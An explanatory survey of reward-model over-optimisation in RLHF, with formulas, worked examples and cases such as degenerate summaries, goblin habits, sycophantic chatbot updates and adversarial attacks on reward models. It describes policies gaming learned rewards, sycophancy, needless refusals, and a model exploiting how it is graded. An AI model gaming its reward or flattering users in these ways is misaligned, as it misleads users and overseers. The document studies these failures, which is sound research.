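# Reward-model over-optimisation in RLHF: lost capability or danger?

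## What does it mean to over-optimise a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule, such as whether an answer is helpful or its tone suits the question. People cannot read every response produced during training, so a second network, the reward model, learns to imitate their judgements and scores the responses in their place. Reward-model over-optimisation happens when the AI model is trained so hard to raise these scores that they keep going up while the responses get worse.

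Researchers first used RLHF on control problems. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was among the first papers to apply it to large pretrained language models. For one set of tasks, people supplied 5,000 comparisons, and the language model then trained on two million of its own responses. That was far more than people had compared, so training needed a reward model that imitated their judgements.

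### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard RLHF recipe dates from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents it in three steps.

Developers start with a language model trained to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good answers (about 10,000 for InstructGPT). The fine-tuned model can hold a conversation. It also serves as the reference model, meaning the model before it is optimised against the reward model.

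Labellers then compare two or more responses to a prompt and pick the best one. Ziegler and colleagues asked for choices because people were inconsistent when scoring quality with a number. Choices are also noisy. When picking the best of four responses, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. To fit that number to choices, developers need an assumption about how scores turn into choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

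$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training then adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over the $n$ recorded comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller chose:

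$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

The reward model's loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to all of those scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to the score of another response to that prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons cannot determine more than these differences, however many are collected.

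The last step is optimisation. The language model being trained is now called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. This cycle then repeats. A much simpler method, best-of-n, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy.

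### How far the policy has moved

Either method changes which responses come out, and researchers measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. In words: take a response that the policy produces, work out how many times more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over the policy's responses. As a formula, with $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model,

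$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is 0 when the two models are identical. For best-of-n it is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 responses and about 10 for the best of 60,000. It isn't symmetric, although people often call it a distance. It grows large when the policy often produces text that the reference model would almost never produce, and much less when the policy merely stops producing something the reference model produces.

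Most RLHF training charges the policy for this movement. The objective is the expected score minus a KL penalty, with a weight $\beta$ that the developers choose:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Ziegler and colleagues explained that the penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. The reward model learned from the reference model's responses, or similar ones, so text unlike those examples is out-of-distribution for it.

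This objective has a known best solution, which is the reference probability times the exponential of the score over the penalty weight, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The proof rearranges the objective for a single prompt into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero when the policy matches $\pi^*$, so matching $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

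To see what $\beta$ does, suppose the reference model gives one of two responses to a prompt, an ordinary one 99% of the time and an odd one 1% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model scores the ordinary response 0 and the odd one 3.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Optimal probability of the odd response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 99.9% |

The arithmetic is the same whether the odd response deserved its 3 or the reward model made a mistake. If it was a mistake, the odd response is an exploit: output that earns a high score through an error in the reward model or in the people who labelled its data. A weak penalty then turns a one-in-a-hundred oddity into nearly everything the policy says. (Real training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues still found a significant gap after two million responses.)

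### Proxy reward, gold reward and the point where they part

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. It differs from what people actually care about, and studying the difference requires a separate measure to treat as the truth, called the gold reward. Human judgement is the natural choice, but collecting enough of it for careful measurement is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score.

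At first, the proxy reward and the gold reward tend to rise together. Over-optimisation is the later stage, when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The definition requires the gold reward to fall. Often it still rises, but more slowly than the proxy, so the policy improves, but by less than its score suggests. Developers should then discount the score, but stopping earlier would have left them with a worse model. Lambert uses the term more broadly, to include chatbots that feel wordy, rigid or fawning after too much RLHF, even where no one has measured a drop.

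Researchers also choose which measure to call "gold", and it may not deserve the name. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, and their labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries 84% and 96% of the time. By the labellers' standard the training succeeded, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. The researchers concluded that the labellers were probably checking for copying, which is quick, and that this was not the kind of quality they had wanted the model to learn.

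### Two things it is easy to confuse with it

Over-optimisation resembles overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. But an over-optimised policy may still do well on new prompts if they are scored by the same reward model. According to Lambert, the problem is that the measure "was never quite right". Testing on held-out prompts, the standard guard against overfitting, therefore won't catch over-optimisation, though checking against a second measure might. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of the reward models. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

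Overfitting in the reward model is one plausible cause of over-optimisation in the policy. A reward model is a network fitted to a limited sample, and it can overfit that sample. Gao and colleagues found that reward models fitted to more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation.

A learned reward also differs from a programmed check. If a maths problem has a known answer, or code comes with unit tests (small programs that run it and compare the results with the expected ones), ordinary software can return a 1 or a 0 without a reward model. Training on such signals is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the absence of reward-model error as its key advantage, and names one remaining failure, which is solutions that pass the check without being correct, such as faulty code that passes weak tests. That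 is also reward hacking, the wider term for scoring well on any training signal without doing what the developers wanted, but a person can read and fix the program at fault. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls a learned reward "an approximation the policy can find the holes in", and those holes are spread through the weights of a neural network. The same guide advises developers to make a task checkable whenever they can.

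### Where learned rewards survive in 2026

Many developers have taken that advice, and much of the reinforcement learning for language models now uses programmed checks, but developers still use learned rewards too. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, then on software engineering, and then in a separate RLHF stage to improve how it follows instructions and interacts with users. In October, the company's report on *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) described an "alignment teacher", a specialist model that gets its chat abilities primarily from RLHF, using data that includes newly collected preferences. Developers pass the skills of such teachers on to a general model, a pattern that *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) finds across that year's recipes.

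That recipe uses a newer kind of reward model than the one described above. It is generative, meaning that a language model writes the assessment as text, and it compares each of the policy's responses with a fixed response from another company's model. An earlier NVIDIA report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), cites several studies as showing that such reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. But the policy still trains against a learned imitation of preference, so it can still exploit the gap between proxy and gold. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, describes combining rule-based rewards with two kinds of learned ones because each has weaknesses the others can offset.

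Learned rewards are still useful for open-ended requests, because no one has a program that checks qualities such as tact. The most direct evidence is in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), which trained models with either a checker or a reward model and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests. Models trained on maths problems scored 29.9 with a checker and 34.3 with a reward model. A model trained on chat prompts with a reward model scored 61.2, and it nearly matched the model trained on maths with a checker on maths and code. The gain on AlpacaEval is large, though some of it may reflect agreement between two learned judges, since a language model also scores the benchmark.

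### Bad in which sense?

A falling gold reward shows that the output has got worse by the measure that counts, but not in what way, and the literature describes two quite different kinds of failure. In discussing the KL penalty, Lambert describes over-optimisation as nonsensical text, with repeated phrases, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters. A model in that state is useless. It has lost abilities it had before, and anyone who reads a few lines can tell.

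Elsewhere in the same book, over-optimisation can lead to misalignment, and the example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. After the update, the chatbot still wrote grammatically but warmly agreed with a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Gao and colleagues had a graver version of this in mind when they gave "avoiding dangerous misalignment of future AI systems" as a reason to study over-optimisation. In such cases the model stays capable but becomes harmful, because training has turned its abilities towards something that scores well but that people would not want if they understood it. A model that has lost capability and one that has become harmful can produce the same pair of curves, with the proxy score rising and the gold score falling.

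## What does a model produce when it is pushed too far?

Because the curves can look alike, someone has to read what the policy wrote. The outputs researchers have published since 2020 fall roughly into three kinds: incoherent text, fluent text that is much the same whatever the prompt, and answers that look normal but are excessively long, apologetic, cautious or cheerful. The kinds overlap, and some take much more reading to notice than others.

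### The "pls halp" summaries

The best-known incoherent outputs come from an OpenAI experiment, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Ziegler and colleagues had had trouble with labellers who seemed to be checking for copying, so Stiennon's team instructed its labellers closely and kept in touch with them throughout. These labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. By the standards of this literature, that makes human judgement a fairly trustworthy gold reward. The training also worked, in that about 70% of the time labellers preferred the larger model's summaries to those written by Reddit users.

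The researchers then tested how far they could optimise against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty weight so that some were lightly optimised and others very heavily. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

The summaries improved under light optimisation. Under heavier optimisation, labellers' preference for them fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, until its predictions were anti-correlated with human preferences. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, adds that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones.

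Over-optimisation also happened with a reward that wasn't learned. The team used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, an older formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Summary quality peaked sooner than it did with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

The most heavily optimised policy whose summaries the team published had moved about 250 nats from the reference model, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the team's two final policies. Over 48 tokens, that is more than 5 nats per token, so a typical token was around 180 times more probable under the policy than under the reference model. Best-of-n would need to draw something like $10^{109}$ responses to move that far.

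OpenAI's account shows what this did to the summary of one post. An athletic 28-year-old in San Jose wants to take up gymnastics and asks whether he has left it too late. One of the more lightly optimised summaries begins "28yo guy would like to get into gymnastics for the first time" and then asks his question, with a slightly odd reference to San Jose. The over-optimised summary begins:

> 28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons

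The output then includes a complaint about harm to the poster's progress "both personally and academically", and ends "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls". The post mentions neither studies nor a policy, and the output omits his actual question.

The other published samples use nearly the same template with different nouns. A landlord "stubbornly postponees" repairing a fridge, and a laid-off worker "stubbornly postponees" looking for a job. "Negatively effecting" and "thoghtwise" recur, and many of the summaries end in "pls halp". About two-thirds of the posts in the dataset were about relationships, so a template for complaining about somebody would have fitted many of them.

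The researchers called these samples long, low-quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but noted that they still conveyed the rough gist of each post, so it isn't quite right to call them gibberish, as people often do. The fridge summary, for example, reports a landlord, a broken fridge and a failed attempt to settle the matter. The policy was still using the post, but it now wrote the same thing every time, in English that nobody would want to read.

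More recent models can fail just as badly. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO on an unmodified reward-model score. The proxy reward kept rising, but after one pass through the data, the responses were more than twice as long as the starting model's, and a language model acting as judge preferred them only 0.4% of the time. Some were incoherent text containing many words that the reward model scored highly, while others were merely verbose, or stayed on topic without doing what the user had asked. This run was the baseline for the researchers' proposed remedy, so they may not have tried very hard to make it work well, but it does show that an ordinary modern model can become nearly worthless in a single pass.

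Incoherent text is the easiest kind to notice, since one reader can spot it in a single response. Developers normally look at samples before releasing a model, so a policy that produces incoherent text is unlikely to reach the public. Developers who watch only the training curve could miss the problem, however, because the proxy reward looks excellent throughout.

### Every story ends at a wedding

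A policy can also lose variety while still writing grammatically. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 LessWrong post, relays the classic example, an anecdote from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers on the summarisation study. While he was at OpenAI, the team accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever opening they gave it, the story would end up describing a wedding party. Usually the plot got there by reasonable steps, but in at least one case the model inserted a section break, dropped the original story and started an unrelated one about a wedding party.

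This evidence is second-hand and should not carry much weight by itself. The post introduces it as "something like this", OpenAI published no samples or curves from the run, and the team tried only prompts from a fiction dataset. As far as Christiano knew, nobody at the company investigated further.

Still, the formula for the optimal policy would lead us to expect this, since the highest-scoring text gets most of the probability when the KL penalty is weak enough. A reward for positive sentiment barely depends on the prompt, so roughly the same text scores highest for every prompt. A further reason Stiennon and colleagues gave for using a KL penalty is that it deters the policy from "collapsing to a single mode", meaning one type of output.

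A wedding is a good way to end a story, so someone grading the stories one at a time could give each a high mark. They would notice the repeated ending only after reading several stories written from different openings.

Sameness does not prove over-optimisation, because other training methods can have much the same effect. Most of the same post is about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that gave almost the same noncommittal answer each time it was asked "are bugs real?" and strongly preferred 97 when asked for a random number up to 100. The author blamed RLHF, as many people did at the time. The post now opens with a correction, because several credible sources told the author that OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF.

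### Goblins

OpenAI documented a milder case of repetition in its released models much more thoroughly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this alarming, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes complaints that "goblin" was appearing in "almost every conversation".

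OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The company then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

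The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. As creature words became more common with the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it, although the reward applied only with the prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the playful outputs contain a goblin, and developers reuse those outputs in later fine-tuning, which makes the next model more likely to produce goblins. The company found many goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent.

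This may not have been reward-model over-optimisation in the strict sense. OpenAI attributes the habit to a "reward signal" without saying that it came from a network trained on human comparisons, and nobody measured a fall in a gold reward. But the case clearly shows how a small error in a reward can become a habit across a whole product, and how hard that is to notice. OpenAI contrasts the goblins with bugs that show up as a falling evaluation score or a spiking training metric. One "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, perhaps charming. OpenAI first checked because users found GPT-5.1 oddly overfamiliar, and the check covered creature words only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked colleagues to include them.

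### Answers that look normal

Most complaints about released chatbots were about more ordinary faults. Lambert's 2026 lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* lists the recurring signs of over-optimisation in early chat models: stock phrases such as "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model", repetition, hedging, too much apology, sycophancy and needless refusals. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds markdown formatting and emojis to the features that policies exploit, and lists response length first.

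Length is the best-measured of these. In the summarisation study, labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models converged on the longest the rules allowed. When OpenAI controlled for length, preference for the larger model's summaries fell from 70% to 65%, so length explains some of the gain but not most of it. The reward model also favoured length more than people did. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits to improve summaries. Where the edits also made a summary shorter, a separate group of people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

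A longer answer may be a better one, and Lambert points out that average users find longer, complete answers more thorough and trustworthy. Detail becomes a problem when the reward model favours it over correctness. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a study of best-of-n, gives an example in which the reward model ranked a detailed, step-by-step response above a concise one, even though only the concise one was correct and followed the required format. Elaborate candidates like this are more likely to appear as n grows. Best-of-n only chooses among responses that the reference model writes, so the exploits it finds will tend to look like this rather than like "pls halp".

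Over-optimisation can also produce needless apologies. In a case study by Huang and colleagues, the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy came to apologise persistently, its rewards inflated, and the training run collapsed. This is only one case, but it shows how a mild symptom can become severe. An apology in one answer is unremarkable, but with continued optimisation the policy may apologise in most answers and eventually produce little else.

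Similar outputs appear in other recent experiments. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) prints sample responses that it labels as exploits. One, marked "overly cautious", opens with an apology and a refusal to advise on self-harm before listing ways to manage stress. Others, on Christmas traditions and cactus care, are marked "overly verbose". In most of the samples in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), the response gradually drifts away from what the user wanted. In that study, adding a length penalty controlled length but still left some overly cautious responses.

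Over-refusal is the hardest sign to attribute to over-optimisation. In 2023, a user asked Meta's Llama 2 Chat how to kill a Linux process, that is, how to stop a program. The model refused on the grounds that it could not help to harm Linux processes "or any other living being". People blamed too much RLHF. Lambert thinks such failures largely reflected an overly cautious period, when safety was one of the few things developers could reliably steer with RLHF. If labellers had rewarded caution and the model had learned it, the reward model had worked as intended and the mistake was in what the developers asked for. One can't tell from the refusal alone whether this happened or the model was over-optimised.

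### When users like the result

Meta ran the most informative recent experiment on inflated answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with "Love", a heart emoji that about 0.1% of messages received. They trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this reward, and tested each on live traffic with at least a million user prompts.

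| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Messages saying "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The responses also became more positive and bubbly. Users often left a heart when they ended a conversation on a warm note, so a farewell such as "Bye! Sending Love!" was an easy way for the model to earn one. The score from a separate reward model for helpfulness fell, and it fell further at the higher weight.

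Before this training, the Love reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real Love reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But none of those versions had been optimised directly for Love reactions, so the test could not show what would happen once one was. Real Love reactions did rise, so in a sense the reward model kept working. Meta's experiment was a success if Love reactions are the gold reward, but if helpfulness is, the chatbot was getting worse as its score improved. Han and colleagues recommended checking helpfulness and factuality separately, and they judged the middle version the best balance.

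In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of responses, with an experimental version tuned for the site's voters. Lambert describes its answers as long, full of emojis and relentlessly enthusiastic, and voters preferred that style. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower when it was added. Meta was tuning for a leaderboard, and no one has published the reward curves, so the case is at most related to over-optimisation.

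Inflated answers are the hardest kind to notice because each one is grammatical, on topic and pleasant. Even reading a hundred may not reveal the problem. Asking people which answers they prefer can make it worse, since the inflation consists of things people reward. Detecting it requires a measurement aimed at the particular symptom, such as a comparison that corrects for length, a count of goodbyes, or XSTest, a benchmark for needless refusals, so someone has to suspect the symptom first. When OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update, offline benchmarks looked good and users in the trial preferred it. Expert testers said that it "felt off", but the company's release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy.

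## Why does a reward model give high scores to bad outputs, and why does training find them?

Reward models have scored a summary ending in "pls halp" and a chatbot's repeated goodbyes above better responses. Any reward model gives the wrong score to a great many possible texts. Most of these errors are harmless because no policy would ever write those texts. An error becomes a problem when training searches for high scores and the policy starts to write texts that the reward model scores too highly.

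### Where the errors come from

The simplest cause is too little data. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Beyond that point, more comparisons helped all of them, and generally helped the larger ones faster. Longer training on the same comparisons did not make up for missing information about preferences. Four passes over a dataset gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as much data gave a substantially higher score.

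The comparisons also cover a narrow range of responses, and the Bradley-Terry loss involves only those. Scores for other responses depend on how the network happens to generalise. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data. They then trained a policy to write responses that one model scored highly and the other scored very low, which shows that the comparisons had not determined those scores.

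Optimisation makes this worse by pushing the policy towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's data, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*).

Other errors come from real patterns in the data. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a label records which response somebody preferred but not why. If the better answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, a reward model can predict many of the labels by favouring length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes such features as predicting labels without tracking quality.

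*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that this is normal. Labellers choose longer responses more often than shorter ones, and RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew of this kind. But length also carries some real information about preferences, because two methods of reducing its influence on the reward made reward models less accurate at predicting them.

Finally, the labels can be wrong. *From Constitutions to Control* fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, an open Google model, which judged responses by Anthropic's written constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model gave it a positive weight. More labels from the same judge would not have corrected the error. Gao and colleagues' experiments leave out this problem because their gold reward model is right by definition, which they name as the main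 limitation of their work.

Wang and colleagues try to explain all this with one idea, the "Proxy Compression Hypothesis". People care about truthfulness, tone, safety and much else, and a reward model reduces these to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score. This description is reasonable, but so broad that it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

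### An example with three responses

A small example shows how a reward model that is nearly always right can still ruin a policy. Suppose the reference model gives one of three responses to a prompt:

| Response | Reference probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.495 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.495 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The reward model ranks the two common responses correctly but scores the rare one wrongly. If developers tested it on pairs of different responses drawn from the reference model, it would pick the better response 96% of the time.

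The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the proxy score and $\beta$ the penalty weight, and then rescales. With $\beta = 1$ the three products are

$$0.495\,e^{1} = 1.346, \qquad 0.495\,e^{0} = 0.495, \qquad 0.01\,e^{1.5} = 0.045$$

They add up to 1.885, and dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.714, 0.263 and 0.024. The expected quality is then $0.714 \times 0.9 + 0.263 \times 0.6 + 0.024 \times 0.1 \approx 0.80$, up from 0.74 for the reference model.

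With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponents become 10, 0 and 15, and the products are about 10,903, 0.495 and 32,690. The exploit now takes three-quarters of the probability and the expected quality drops to 0.30. The same steps give the other rows:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Good | Mediocre | Exploit | Expected proxy score | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (no change) | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 0.51 | 0.74 |
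| 1 | 71.4% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 84.0% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 85.6% | 1.6% | 12.8% | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 25.0% | under 0.1% | 75.0% | 1.37 | 0.30 |

At first, most of the probability moves from the mediocre response to the good one, which the reward model correctly scores higher. Once $\beta$ has fallen to 0.25, the mediocre response has hardly any probability left, so any further rise in the score has to come from moving probability from the good response to the exploit. The good response and the exploit become equally likely at a $\beta$ of about 0.13.

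There is a general rule behind the table. If $q$ is quality and the penalty weakens, so that $1/\beta$ grows, then

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{d(1/\beta)} = \operatorname{Var}(r), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{d(1/\beta)} = \operatorname{Cov}(q, r)$$

where the variance and covariance are taken over the responses the policy currently gives. A variance is never negative, so the expected proxy score can't fall. Quality rises only while score and quality go together among the current responses. In the example that stops near $\beta = 0.45$, and quality falls from there on.

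This helps to explain how the reward model in the summarisation experiment could predict people's preferences well at first and end up anti-correlated with them. At $\beta = 0.1$, nearly every pair of different responses consists of the good one and the exploit, and the reward model always scores the exploit higher. The policy has moved to responses that the unchanged reward model misjudges. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes RLHF as "exponential tilting" and argues that it can amplify an error in a learned reward.

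The numbers are invented, and different ones can give a different outcome. If the exploit had scored 0.9 instead of 1.5, still far more than it deserved, the good response would have come to dominate and quality would have risen towards 0.9. Under strong optimisation, it matters most whether the reward model is right about the responses it ranks highest, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to that.

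### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In the example, a single mistake causes the whole problem, but optimisation can separate a proxy from its goal in other ways. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues applied the list to reward models.

The regressional effect comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward $\hat X$ is the gold reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, perhaps because the labellers were inconsistent. A response with a very high proxy score is then probably both good and lucky, so it will tend to be worse than its score suggests. If $X$ and $Z$ are normally distributed, the expected gold reward for a given proxy score $\hat x$ is

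$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction is the slope of an ordinary regression of $X$ on $\hat X$, because the covariance of $X$ with $X+Z$ is $\operatorname{Var}(X)$ and the variance of $X+Z$ is the sum in the denominator. If signal and noise have equal variances, the slope is one half, and a response that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better. If the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, the same response is on average 0.4 points better.

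The slope stays above zero however noisy the proxy is, as long as some responses are better than others, so a higher proxy score always predicts a higher gold reward. Noise of this kind makes the gains from optimisation smaller than the proxy score suggests, but it cannot make quality fall. The gold reward did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so they concluded that either the noise broke the formula's assumptions or another effect was involved.

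The result depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same model, in which the proxy is the goal plus an error, with different error distributions. Normally distributed errors give only a weak version of Goodhart's law. If very large errors are common enough (the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and the highest scores come mostly from enormous errors.

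Extremal effects arise when high-scoring outputs lie outside the range where the proxy was learned. Gao and colleagues' example is a dataset in which longer answers are always better. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, so the policy writes answers longer than any in the data, past the point where extra length helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply at some point. Gao and colleagues expected them to account for most of the fall in gold reward they saw.

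Length can also predict quality without contributing to it, for example if informative answers are both longer and better. A reward model trained on such data learns to score longer answers higher, and a policy trained on that reward can then pad its answers without making them more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term "causal" for cases like this, where intervening on the system breaks the correlation. Gao and colleagues thought that in their experiments this effect would look much the same as noise.

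The adversarial effect requires a second agent with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The equivalent in preference learning would be a policy that uses information about how it is graded to produce outputs that score well instead of outputs that help the user. In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

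### Attacking reward models on purpose

A few errors at the top of the ranking can matter a lot, but ordinary accuracy tests can't show how common these errors are. Researchers have therefore looked for them directly.

Bukharin and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as an attacker. It earned a high reward for responses that the target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored very low. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacker's response above an ordinary one but human judges preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced each response. For comparison, the team also trained a policy against each target in the usual way, but for three times the length that gave the best results.

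| Target reward model | Attack succeeded | Plain over-optimisation succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% |

These were among the best reward models on the standard benchmark, and each had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model did not penalise gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest one rewarded missing punctuation. Responses that got undeservedly high scores from one Nemotron model did not get them from the other.

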